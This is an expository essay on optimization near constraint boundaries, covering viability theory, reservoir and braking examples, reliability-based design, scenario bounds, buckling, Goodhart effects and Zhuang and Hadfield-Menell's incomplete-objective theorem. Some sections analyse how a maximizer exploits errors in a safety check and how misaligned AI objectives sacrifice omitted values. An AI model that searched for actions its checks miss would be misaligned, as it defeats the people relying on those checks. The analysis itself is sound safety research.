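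With the random operator, the next level is equally likely to be anywhere between the marks that is within 2 units of the present level. From level 6 the average next level is 6. From level 2 it is 3, and from level 10 it is 9, so near either mark the level tends to move back towards the middle. In the long run, the time spent around each level is proportional to the width of the range of possible next levels, which is 4 units in the middle and 2 at the marks. The lake therefore spends about 18% of its time within one unit of a mark, compared with 25% if all levels were equally common.

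The random operator behaves this way partly because the valve's range is centred on the inflow. If the inflow were 1, the average release at middle water levels would be 2, so the level would sink. It would then hover around 3, where the permitted releases run from 0 to 2 and their average matches the inflow.

### Drift, jump and rest

A system's approach to a limit differs from its behaviour once there. *Drift* is a gradual approach under a rule that does not depend on the limit, as when the inert operator lets the lake fall by half a unit a day. A *jump* is a sudden change of action at the limit, such as the seller's cut from 4 to 2. *Rest* means staying at the limit.

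The seller and the inert operator can both come to rest at level 2, and an observer who saw only the lake at that level could not tell them apart. Only the seller has a reason to be there. The seller is pressing against the limit and so has a positive multiplier, while the inert operator is not. If the regulator lowers the mark to 1, the seller releases 3 and takes the lake straight to the new mark. The inert operator, who had already cut the release to 2, keeps releasing that amount, so the lake stays at the old mark.

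### Why the permission does not steer

If an agent can change its action at any instant, the regulation map restricts it only at the edge of the set, where the resulting velocity must not point outward. Aubin (1992), in *Static and Dynamic Issues in Economic Theory*, defines this condition using the contingent cone, the set of directions in which a system can start to move while staying close to the set. In the interior, the cone contains every direction, because a short enough move never reaches the edge.

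When every state in the set is viable, the permission does not determine which way the system moves from an interior state. Aubin and Frankowska (1984) write in *Heavy Viable Trajectories of Controlled Systems* that in the interior "any regulating control will work". In the reservoir, the selection rule alone determines whether the lake rises, falls or stays still between levels 4 and 8.

Aubin (1993), in *Anti-Pollution Tax Policy*, accepts that viability may not narrow the choice enough and that a further selection mechanism is needed, for which he proposes inertia.

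### Heavy solutions

A *heavy* solution keeps the same control until keeping it would threaten viability, then changes it as slowly as possible. Formally, it minimizes the speed of the control at each instant, among the speeds that keep the control inside the regulation map, so the control stays constant whenever a speed of zero is available. Aubin and Frankowska defined heavy solutions in their 1984 paper, and *Smooth and Heavy Solutions to Control Problems* (Aubin, 1985) presents them as a description of how large biological, economic and social systems evolve.

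Aubin and Frankowska distinguish between two cases at the boundary. If the current control moves the system inward, the control can stay the same. If it moves the system outward, there is a crisis, and the system must find another control that turns it back. If the search fails, the system leaves the set and, in their terminology, dies. Aubin's 1993 paper adds another option, relaxing the constraints until the state lies in the interior of the new set. For example, a water company might ask for a lower mark instead of releasing less water.

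The inert operator is a heavy operator in discrete steps. At level 2, a release of 2.5 would break the limit, so the operator makes the smallest change that avoids this and cuts the release to 2. A release of 2 holds any level steady, so the operator never has to change it again. Aubin calls the set of states that a constant control can keep viable forever the *viability niche* of that control, and notes that a heavy solution that enters a niche stays in it.

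In the reservoir, a constant release of exactly 2 has the whole lake as its niche, and every other constant release has an empty niche. Starting from level 8, the lake reaches the lower mark after 60 steps with a constant release of 2.1, and the upper mark after 20 steps with 1.9. An operator who never changes the release therefore ends up at one of the edges unless the release happens to match the inflow. Which edge depends on whether the release is above or below the inflow, and that may have nothing to do with what anyone wants.

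Aubin's 1993 paper applies the idea to pollution taxes. Production must stay high enough to meet basic needs and low enough to avoid intolerable pollution. It grows on its own, and a tax slows it. A heavy government leaves the tax alone until production reaches the upper limit, then raises it. Aubin wanted to know why governments raise such taxes in jumps and at the last moment, when they could have acted much earlier, and why some rates then seem to stay forever. The model gives one possible answer, though he warns against reading more into such modest models than they contain.

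His other analogy comes from fossils. Aubin and Frankowska cite the palaeontologist Williamson's study of 3,300 fossils from 13 mollusc species in Kenya's Lake Turkana. The species stayed much the same for very long periods but changed quickly on two occasions, apparently after the lake's water level dropped. Aubin and Frankowska find the record consistent with heavy solutions, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism, since other processes could produce the same pattern. Unlike in the inert operator's run, the boundary itself may have moved. If the drop in water level changed which forms could survive, the boundary moved towards the species, so they could meet it without drifting.

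The jump at the limit may be impossible if controls can only change gradually. Aubin's 1992 paper handles this by bounding how fast the control can change and working with pairs of state and control. If the reservoir's valve can move by at most 0.1 per step, an operator releasing 2.5 has to start cutting at level 3. The next releases are 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2, and the lake stops falling exactly at its lower mark. If the valve is still at 2.5 when the level reaches 2.9, the lake will fall below the mark. The operator has to act earlier with a slow valve, but one who waits as long as possible still ends up at the boundary.

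Inertia is of little use where no permitted action exists. *A viability approach to the coupling of climate and economic systems* (2010) discusses *persistent* evolutions alongside heavy ones. Persistent evolutions stay within the limits for as long as they can. With an inflow of 5, the reservoir has no viable states. Starting from level 8, a persistent operator opens the valve fully and keeps the water within the marks for two steps, whereas an operator who keeps releasing 2.5 lets it rise above the upper mark on the first step.

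### Slow solutions

A *slow* solution uses the smallest permitted control at each instant, whereas a heavy solution keeps changes in the control small. Aubin proves in his 1992 paper that slow solutions exist under regularity conditions on the dynamics and the regulation map.

When the reservoir is at level 8, the smallest permitted release is 0. Releasing 0 raises the level to 10 in one step, and from then on the operator has to release 2 to keep it from rising further. An operator who always releases as little as permitted therefore reaches the upper mark sooner than the seller reaches the lower one.

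Even with the same licence and reservoir, the result depends on what counts as zero. If the operator measures the control as release minus inflow, the smallest control is a release of 2, and the lake stays at 8 forever.

Muellers (1994), in *Regulation of Oscillatory Systems Subjected to Viability Constraints*, studies a similar rule for an oscillator. Her introductory example is a system whose position x must stay between −b and b while its swings grow by themselves:

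x″ − 2ax′ + ω²x = force, with the force between −c and c and 0 < a < ω.

Without any force, the system eventually swings past its limits unless it starts at rest in the centre. With force available, a controller can keep it within those limits from a larger set D of positions and velocities. D is the viability kernel, and like the car's kernel it depends on speed as well as position.

Muellers looks for solutions that use force only when viability is at stake. In the example, the system moves freely until it reaches the boundary of D, where it needs the maximum force, c. Its position may still be short of b then, just as the car is still 40 m from the wall when the driver has to brake. For a two-dimensional class of such systems, Muellers shows how full force then moves the system along the boundary of D to the position limit, where its velocity is zero.

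The term ω²x pulls the oscillator back towards the centre, so it doesn't have to rest at the boundary of D. But it can stay unforced forever only at the centre, so it keeps returning to the boundary and needs a push each time. In other systems, Muellers finds larger regions where free oscillation can continue forever, and a minimally forced system that starts in one of them never needs to meet the boundary.

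### Braking at the last moment

An optimizer can follow the same kind of path. For example, a driver might want to reach the wall as soon as possible without hitting it. The car is 100 m away, travelling at the speed limit of 20 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². The fastest safe plan is to stay at 20 m/s for 3 seconds, which covers 60 m, and then brake fully for 4 seconds. The car stops at the wall after 7 seconds. Braking evenly from the start, at 2 m/s², would take 10 seconds.

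No safe plan is faster than braking late. At a distance of d metres, a car can still stop only if its speed is at most √(10d) m/s, and the speed limit is 20 m/s. The late-braking driver always travels at the lower of these two speeds. Over the last 40 m, the car moves along the boundary of the viability kernel, where full braking is the only permitted action, and it reaches the boundary of the constraint set only at the end.

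A driver in no hurry may do the same. An inert driver who is already coasting keeps coasting until the kernel's boundary forces a change, and a driver who always uses the least force also coasts until then. All three brake at 40 m, so the braking point alone doesn't show that anyone is optimizing.

The drivers behave differently if each starts with a foot already on the brake, slowing the car at 3 m/s². The inert driver keeps braking at that rate and stops 33 m short of the wall. The hurried driver releases the brake at once and returns to 20 m/s as quickly as the car allows.

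### The boundary result in the Ramsey model

The driver and the seller reach their limits because their objectives point that way. A result from growth economics may seem to show that every optimizer does so. In the Ramsey model, a planner divides output between consumption, which gives people utility now, and capital, which increases later output. Bonneuil and Boucekkine (2009), in *Sustainability, Optimality, and Viability in the Ramsey model*, add a minimum level of consumption and a bound on how fast consumption can change. Capital per worker, k, then follows

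k′ = f(k) − (n + δ)k − c,

where f(k) is output, n is population growth, δ is depreciation and c is consumption.

The viability kernel contains the combinations of capital and consumption from which the planner can keep consumption above the minimum. In its interior, any change in consumption is viable for the moment. At its high-consumption edge, the planner must cut consumption as fast as the bound allows to remain viable, much as the driver at 40 m can only brake.

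Bonneuil and Boucekkine prove that the best viable path lies on the viability boundary of an auxiliary system. This system has an extra coordinate, y, which records how much discounted utility the planner still has to deliver. It falls as people consume:

y′ = −w(c)e^(−ρt),

where w is utility and ρ is the discount rate. A starting value of y is feasible if the planner can deliver that much utility while respecting the limits. The best attainable utility is the highest feasible y, so an optimal path starts on the boundary in the direction of y.

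The same construction works for the owner who wants the lake at 6. This owner gets one point for every step that ends at 6. Over three steps from level 8, the owner can promise 3 points but not 4. A promise of 3 is therefore on the boundary of the feasible promises, and the only way to keep it is to hold the lake at 6, in the middle of its permitted range.

So the theorem holds whether or not the optimum reaches the real limits on consumption or capital. In one of the paper's computed examples, consumption ends near the steady state of the ordinary Ramsey model. Bonneuil and Boucekkine also examine the ordinary optimal path, on which consumption may jump at the start. That path respects the minimum consumption level throughout if the minimum is below steady-state consumption and the economy starts with enough capital, but it begins below the minimum if the economy starts with too little.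 The theorem gives a method for computing constrained optima, and it doesn't show that optimizing planners push consumption or capital to its limit.

### Random choice in many dimensions

The random operator's tendency to move back inside is less reassuring in higher dimensions, because more of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Reducing the ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99 once for each dimension. In 100 dimensions, this leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the volume, so the outer 1% of the radius holds the other 63%.

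| Dimensions | Share of volume in the outer 1% of the radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

A point drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball is usually very close to the surface, just as a random choice of 20 settings usually puts at least one near its limit. If an agent's choices lie near the boundary of a permitted set with many dimensions, that alone is poor evidence that the agent is optimizing.

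The random point is still far from where an optimizer would go. An optimizer with a linear objective moves the full radius in its preferred direction. A uniformly random point typically lies only about a tenth of the radius from the centre along that direction, because its distance from the centre is spread over 100 dimensions.

The same effect appears over time if random operators run 100 separate reservoirs. Each lake is within 0.1 of one of its marks only about 1.5% of the time, but if the lakes are independent, at least one of them is that close about 77% of the time. Which lake is close keeps changing, because each lake's level soon moves away from the mark. In contrast, 100 early sellers would keep all their lakes at the lower mark every day.

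Chance can also affect which systems remain to be observed. Aubin notes in his 1993 paper that a state is more robust the farther it is from the boundary, and suggests that after some time only the paths farthest from the boundary will remain. If systems near the boundary die more often, more of the survivors will be well inside it than their selection rules alone would produce.

### Settling for enough

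A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. Its behaviour is undefined until someone adds a rule for choosing among the acceptable options, which may lead to very different outcomes. Satisficing alone therefore does not ensure that an agent avoids the optimizer's path to the boundary.

Suppose an operator is satisfied with selling at least 2 units of water a day. At level 8, any release from 2 to 4 meets this threshold. An operator who tries small releases first and stops at the first acceptable one releases 2, and the lake stays at 8. An operator who starts with the valve fully open and works downwards releases 4, and the lake falls to level 2 just as it does under the early seller. The threshold would also allow the operator to hand the valve to that seller.

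With the threshold, choosing at random among the acceptable releases also moves the lake toward the lower mark, rather than pushing it back as it did without the threshold. The release is never less than the inflow, so the level can never rise. Once the level is below 4, its remaining distance to the lower mark halves on average at each step.

One reply is that a satisficer also wants to save effort, so it takes the easiest acceptable option. This defines its behaviour, but only because it now chooses whichever acceptable option takes the least effort. If effort means adjusting the valve, an operator who finds the valve set to 2.5 leaves it there, and the lake reaches its lower mark after 12 steps.

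## What errors in a constraint do to a system at its edge

A driver who brakes at the last possible moment stops at the wall only if the brakes are as strong as the driver believes. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the car must decelerate at its full 5 m/s² to stop in time. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s², which is 2% less, the car needs 40.8 m to stop and hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s, or 14% of its initial speed. With the same weak brakes, a driver who starts braking at 45 m stops about 4 m short of the wall.

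Operating at the edge of the permitted set is dangerous when the limit is in the wrong place, or when the system doesn't end up exactly where the agent aims. Without these errors, it would do no harm.

### Breaches in the reservoir

Suppose the reservoir's inflow is either 1.5 or 2.5, with equal odds, and the operator must set the release before knowing which. An operator who wants the lake as low as permitted, and plans for the average inflow of 2, aims for the lower mark, which is a level of 2. The lake ends the day at 1.5 or 2.5, so it falls below the mark half the time. If the operator aims for 2.5 instead, the lake ends the day at 2 or 3 and never falls below the mark.

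Reducing the error does not make the first operator breach the limit less often. If the inflow were either 1.99 or 2.01, the lake would still breach the limit half the time, though only by 0.01. The same is true of any error equally likely to fall on either side, as long as the operator aims exactly at the limit.

A breach also matters less if the system can recover from it. At level 1.5 the operator can let the lake refill the next day. A car at the edge of its viability kernel is already braking as hard as it can, so the driver can't make up for weak brakes.

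Some errors persist. If the water gauge reads 0.3 too high, an operator who aims for 2 keeps the lake at 1.7 and breaches the mark every day. If it reads 0.3 too low, the lake stays at 2.3 and never breaches the mark. Among many lakes, if half the gauges read high and half read low, the same half of the lakes would be in breach every day. Their operators could not tell from the gauges, which would always read 2.

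### Reliability-based design

Engineers who optimize designs by computer have the same problem. *Reliability Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints* (2007) notes that optimizing a design without accounting for uncertainty usually pushes it to its limits and leaves little or no room for error.

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, measured the effect for two telecommunication satellites that share a rocket. They maximized how long the first satellite could hold its position in orbit, subject to limits on launch mass, propellant and the time each satellite takes to reach its orbit. They first optimized with no uncertainty. Then they let 18 quantities vary, such as thruster efficiency and the amount of propellant loaded, and used 10,000 simulated draws to estimate how often the design would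 break each limit.

| Limit | At the optimum | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time to orbit, first satellite | active | 50.45% |
| Propellant, first satellite | active | 50.30% |
| Time to orbit, second satellite | slack | 0.0% |
| Propellant, second satellite | slack | 0.0% |
| Launch mass | slack | 0.0% |

The two active limits depend on almost entirely different uncertain quantities. If they fail independently, the design meets both about 25% of the time. With ten such limits, it would meet all of them about 0.1% of the time.

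*Reliability-based design* replaces each limit with a limit on the probability of exceeding it. For example, the chance of needing more propellant than the tank holds must stay below some small ε. The optimizer may still go to the edge, but the engineers have chosen the failure rate there. For the satellites, this cut the two failure rates to 0.00% and 0.26% but shortened their service by about four months.

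Sapin and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of tightening each active limit by a fixed number of standard deviations and optimizing again. The last column shows what a normally distributed error would give.

| Margin | Time to orbit | Propellant | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.45% | 50.30% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 15.9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 2.3% |
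| 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

These rates come from simulations, so their accuracy depends on the distributions the simulations assume. If the error is normal but its real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a margin set at three standard deviations is really only 1.5, and the failure rate is 6.7%.

### Choosing among actions that pass a faulty check

When an agent chooses among many actions and a check makes a separate error on each, the process of choosing can favour the actions the check got wrong. The satellite case is different, because using an optimizer to choose the design does not make the thrusters less efficient.

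Suppose an agent can choose from 100 actions. Ninety are safe and always pass the check. The other ten are unsafe, and each has a higher reward than any safe action. Each unsafe action has a 16% chance of passing by mistake, which is roughly the chance that a check with normally distributed error would pass an action one standard deviation beyond the limit.

A maximizer takes the highest-scoring action that passes the constraint, so it picks an unsafe one whenever any of the ten unsafe actions passes. The chance that none passes is 0.84¹⁰, or 17.5%, which means the maximizer picks an unsafe action 82.5% of the time.

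Now suppose the agent picks at random among the actions that pass. On average, 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 unsafe actions pass alongside the 90 safe ones, so the chance of picking an unsafe one is about 1.6/91.6, or 1.7%. (The exact value is the average of K/(90 + K) over the number K of unsafe actions that pass, and it also rounds to 1.7%.)

Without the check, the random chooser would pick an unsafe action 10% of the time and the maximizer always would. The check cuts the random chooser's rate to about a sixth but the maximizer's by less than a fifth. A larger menu with the same share of unsafe actions widens the gap:

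| Actions, one in ten unsafe | Maximizer picks an unsafe action | Random chooser does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 58% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 1.7% |

With 100 actions, to make the maximizer as safe as the random chooser is now, the check could pass each unsafe action no more than about 0.17% of the time, an error rate about 90 times lower than its current one.

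These figures assume that the check's errors are independent. If all ten unsafe actions shared one flaw, so that they passed or failed together, the maximizer would pick an unsafe action only 16% of the time. The figures also assume that unsafe actions have higher payoffs. If payoffs were unrelated to safety, the maximizer would pick unsafe actions no more often than the random chooser. Finally, the example assumes that the maximizer can compare every action that passes but has no information about what the check tends to miss. If it could search for actions the check tends to miss, or create them, it would pick unsafe ones more often.

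A fourth assumption is that all unsafe actions are equally hard to catch. If the error is normally distributed, an action three standard deviations beyond the limit passes only about 0.13% of the time. At least one of ten such actions passes about 1.3% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost certainly passes. A small search therefore tends to make mistakes just beyond the limit, while a large one can also find actions far beyond it.

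Language models that write several answers and submit one that passes a check face a similar problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. If the answers to a given task are independent and equally likely to be correct, writing more of them does not make an accepted answer less likely to be correct. Similarly, the random chooser's rate hardly changes in the table.

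The paper also points out that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent. In the example with 100 actions, suppose the agent runs the check three times on each action and goes by the majority. If each run has an independent 16% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe action, the majority wrongly passes it about 6.9% of the time, and the maximizer's rate falls to 51%. But if the check always passes some unsafe actions and never passes the others, repeating it leaves the rate unchanged.

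More attempts can do harm even when the system stops at the first answer that passes. Easy tasks are soon finished, so later attempts go mostly to tasks the model can't do, where anything that passes is likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that on programming tasks, if a wrong answer that passes does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models it examines. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds a gap between automatic and manual marking at every number of samples. Sampling more did not remove the false positives, which were more common on harder problems.

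### Limits drawn from past cases

Sometimes an agent has to work out a limit from past cases alone. Suppose the reservoir operator has records of how far the lake ended above or below its planned level on each of 99 days. The operator then plans for the lowest level that would have kept the water at or above the mark on all of those days.

This plan lies exactly at the limit set from the records, because the water would have just touched the mark on the worst recorded day. The water will pass the mark the next day only if that day is worse than all 99 recorded days. If nothing distinguishes the new day from the recorded ones, each of the 100 days is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance of a breach is at most 1%.

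The *scenario approach* extends this reasoning to decisions with several variables. An optimizer takes the best decision that satisfies N sampled cases, each of which rules out some decisions. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, consider convex problems, in which every mixture of two decisions that satisfy a case also satisfies it. They prove that with d decision variables, the expected chance that the optimum violates a new case is at most

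d/(N + 1).

The bound follows from drawing N + 1 cases and setting one aside at random. If the best decision for the other N violates that case, putting it back changes the optimum. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, call a case whose removal changes the optimum a *support constraint*. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of these, so the probability that the decision violates the case set aside is at most d/(N + 1).

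The operator can therefore bound the risk at the edge from d and N alone, without knowing how large the errors are or how they are distributed. The bound holds only if the optimizer makes the best choice. Calafiore and Campi contrast it with an earlier bound that covers every decision consistent with the sample. An agent that picks another corner of the permitted region may run a larger risk than d/(N + 1).

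Campi and Garatti also work out how much the risk can vary around its average. In their example, they draw 1,650 random points in a plane and find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The three variables are the strip's slope, height and width. The chance that more than 1% of future points will fall outside the strip is about 1 in 100,000.

The guarantee weakens as the optimizer gains more variables to adjust. With 400 variables and 1,000 cases, the bound is about 40%, and some problems reach it. Once there are more variables than cases, the bound is uninformative. The variables are much like the unsafe actions in the earlier example, since each gives the optimizer another way to use a gap in the testing.

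In practice, the optimum often depends on fewer than d cases. Garatti and Campi, in *Risk and Complexity in Scenario Optimization*, show how to estimate the risk once the optimum is known, by counting these cases, which are called support constraints. Support constraints are always active, meaning that the chosen decision lies exactly on their boundaries, so the risk is closely tied to how many past cases limit the decision.

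All of this assumes that the sampled cases are independent and that future cases come from the same distribution. Records from 99 wet days give little information about a drought. The assumption also fails if the decision changes the cases, for example if farmers downstream start taking more water once the operator releases more. If the probability of any event could differ by up to 5 percentage points between the past and the future, the bound becomes d/(N + 1) plus 5 points, and a longer record does not reduce the added 5 points. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) derives guarantees that allow for a gap between the sampled and the true distribution. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) connects the scenario bounds with conformal prediction, a method that turns forecasts into ranges that contain the true value at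 a guaranteed rate.

The bound also limits how often violations happen but not how bad they are. Calafiore and Campi give an example in which a quantity x should be as small as possible, but must be at least 1,000,000 in one case in a million and at least 0 in all others. An optimizer whose sample doesn't include the rare case chooses 0, which satisfies the constraint in every other case but falls short by 1,000,000 in the rare one.

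### Structures optimized against buckling

Structural engineers found that optimization can also make a design more sensitive to error. A thin-walled column can buckle under load either by bending as a whole or by crumpling in its walls. With a fixed amount of material, a wider column resists bending better but has thinner walls, which crumple at a lower load. The column fails in whichever way takes less load, so an optimizer tends to widen it until both would happen at the same load, which makes both constraints active.

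For a perfect column, that is the strongest design. Real columns are slightly bent or uneven, and a small flaw can let the two modes reinforce each other, so the column fails well below the load at which either mode should occur. The structural engineers Thompson and Hunt drew attention to this in the 1970s. In the standard theory, the loss of strength can grow with the square root of the flaw, much as the car's impact speed did with the shortfall in braking. If a flaw of 1 part in 10,000 reduces the strength by 1%, a flaw of 1 part in 100 reduces it by 10%.

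In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels with a program that uses linear buckling theory, which predicts when a perfect structure starts to buckle. In all five panels, buckling modes interacted significantly in the final failure. This supports the proposed mechanism but does not show how much the optimization reduced the panels' strength.

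*Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025) uses a simulation to compare designs before and after optimization under a limit on the predicted buckling load. The simulation applied a sideways force to each design, one-thousandth of the main load, which the optimizer had not taken into account. The original design kept carrying load beyond its predicted buckling point, while the optimized designs failed before reaching theirs. When the optimization also included behaviour just after buckling begins, the design was stable and less sensitive to imperfections.

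The satellites violated their limits about half the time because the optimizer had left no margin for error. In the trusses and frames, the optimizer also chose designs for which the prediction was too optimistic.

Such sensitivity can also have causes other than optimization. *Happy catastrophe*, a review of research on elastic instability, describes how imperfections or shocks can make some thin structures, such as evenly compressed cylinders, buckle well below the load that linear theory predicts. These cylinders can lose four-fifths of their theoretical strength.

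### Errors on the safe side

An error in a limit does no harm at the edge if it can only make the limit stricter, so that every action the enforced limit permits is safe. However strongly the optimizer pushes toward the limit, the only loss is what it could have gained from safe actions that the limit forbids.

Suppose the check on the 100 actions never passes an unsafe one but has a 16% chance of rejecting each safe one. On average, about 76 safe actions remain. The maximizer may miss the best safe action because the check rejected it, but it never picks an unsafe one.

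Engineers can sometimes arrange for a constraint to err only on the safe side. The shield for the hot water tank assumes full inflow and no outflow for three seconds, so if the real tank never fills faster than that, the shield errs only towards caution. Calafiore and Campi draw the same distinction between two ways of simplifying a problem with uncertain constraints. Standard relaxation methods generally give a set inside the true one, so its edge is safe, whereas sampling gives a set that contains the true one, so its edge may lie outside the true set.

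Whether an error is safe depends on which limit the agent pushes toward. If a lake's gauge reads 0.3 too low, an operator who sells as much water as the lower mark allows will stop while the lake is still 0.3 above that mark. If the next operator wants the lake full and fills it until the gauge reads 10, the water will reach 10.3, which is above the upper mark.

Tests on ordinary designs may not show whether a constraint errs on the safe side. The original truss held beyond its predicted buckling load, so an engineer who had tested only that truss would have concluded that the prediction was safe, but the optimized trusses buckled below their predicted loads.

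## What happens to things of value that the constraints leave out

Suppose the reservoir's gauge is exact, its inflow never varies, and its operator always keeps the water between the marks. The operator now sells electricity at a price that alternates daily between high and low, so it releases 4 units on each high-price day and nothing on each low-price day. The reservoir's level alternates between 6 and 4, well within its limits. Downstream, the river alternately floods and runs dry, which kills the fish that spawn there.

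The licence has no limit on how much the flow may vary, and the operator earns nothing from living fish. The limits the licence does set are in the right place, and nobody breaks them.

### Goodhart effects

The licence may once have protected the fish by accident. If earlier operators released about 2 units every day, their records would show a healthy river whenever the lake was between its marks. Once an operator began to follow prices, a lake between its marks no longer meant a healthy river.

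In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a *Goodhart effect* occurs when the statistical relationship between a goal and its *proxy*, the measure that stands in for it, collapses under optimization. The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

Such a collapse can happen in several ways. Selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise, intervening on a measure can break its causal link to the goal, and other agents can exploit the measure for their own ends. In the *extremal* form, which applies to the river, optimization pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal.

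Suppose the benefit of some quantity x is x − x²/100. Anyone who has only seen values up to 5 could take the benefit to be x, since at 5 it is 4.75. But the benefit peaks at x = 50, and an optimizer that pushes x to 100 gets nothing. The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which is different above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such changes make the extremal form harder to anticipate than the effect of noise.

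A permitted set can itself produce a Goodhart effect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator permits every state that scores at least c on the proxy. Raising c is a form of optimization, because it leaves only states with more extreme scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Suppose a score is the sum of the goal and an independent error. If both are normally distributed with the same spread, on average half of a very high score comes from the goal, so stricter selection keeps helping. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores consist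 almost entirely of error, and selecting for them does little for the goal, as in the weak form.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective leaves out some of the things people value. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility U rises with every one. The agent's objective depends on only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those J.

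Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. The function C is continuous and rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. An agent working within a permitted set fits this model if its second objective takes the place of the incomplete objective.

Their first theorem is that if the agent settles at a state s*, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum there. The proof supposes that some omitted attribute k is still above bₖ and derives a contradiction:

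1. The agent can lower attribute k slightly. Its objective does not depend on k, so its score stays the same.
2. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering k frees some resources, and C is now strictly below zero.
3. Because C is continuous, the agent can spend those resources on a small increase in an attribute that the objective includes.
4. The new state is feasible and scores higher, so s* was not the best state for the agent, and the agent would not have settled there.

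An agent will sacrifice an omitted attribute if it has another use for the resources, even when it doesn't dislike the attribute. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a department that maximizes its number of publications. Significance and originality take time that could go into more papers, so the department ends up publishing variations of the same paper.

The theorem covers only the end of the process. As Neth points out, it doesn't show how fast the agent gets there, and people may be better off for part of that time.

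### How large the loss can be

An attribute's minimum may be tolerable or terrible. Neth uses an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, whose sum is the true value. Resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the agent maximizes happiness alone, the result depends on how low beauty can go. Extending the example to lower minimums gives:

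| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness reached | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.32, but the agent gives up any amount of beauty to get slightly closer to that figure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which losses of this kind have no limit, meaning that for any utility level u and any omitted attribute, utility ends up at or below u if that attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective if and only if, for each u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u (C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u) is compact, which here means closed and bounded. In other words, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u.

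Neth also gives a case in which the condition fails. Resources limit x + y to at most 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the agent maximizes y. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If x can fall to −10, y rises to 15 and the true value is 20. If x can fall to −100, the true value is 110. The agent still drives x, the omitted attribute, to its minimum, but people gain from every reduction.

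Neth argues that the compactness condition does not establish that optimization does harm in any particular case, because the minimum may not be low enough to leave the world worse off than it started. In the first row of the table, the total of 4.25 is an improvement if the world started with 2 of each attribute, but not if it started with 3 of each. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although an incomplete objective can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

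He proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the current one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that an agent that settles leaves people worse off than they were. The condition holds when the world starts with 3 of each attribute, because the total is then 6 and no feasible state without beauty exceeds 4.25.

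### Floors under the omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Their plot shows utility rising at first, levelling off and then falling quickly as the system optimizes this objective. Utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers include.

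Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example has no limits set by the designers, but such limits are easy to add. In the last row, each omitted attribute must stay at 3 or above.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Highest total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
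| Maximizing revenue plus quality | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with floors of 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 18.8 |

With the floors, diversity and well-being both settle at exactly 3, the lowest value allowed. The reason is the same as in the proof of the first theorem. A floor only raises the minimum, and the agent still has a better use for any resources beyond those needed to meet it.

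Yet the floors reduce the optimizer's shortfall from the best possible total by about four-fifths, from 5.9 to 1.2. With them, the result is better than the starting point instead of worse.

The floors do not need to be precise to help. Floors of 1 give a total of 16, and floors of 5 give the full 20. Floors of 7 are too strict and bring the total back to 16, because they leave only enough resources for 1 unit each of revenue and quality.

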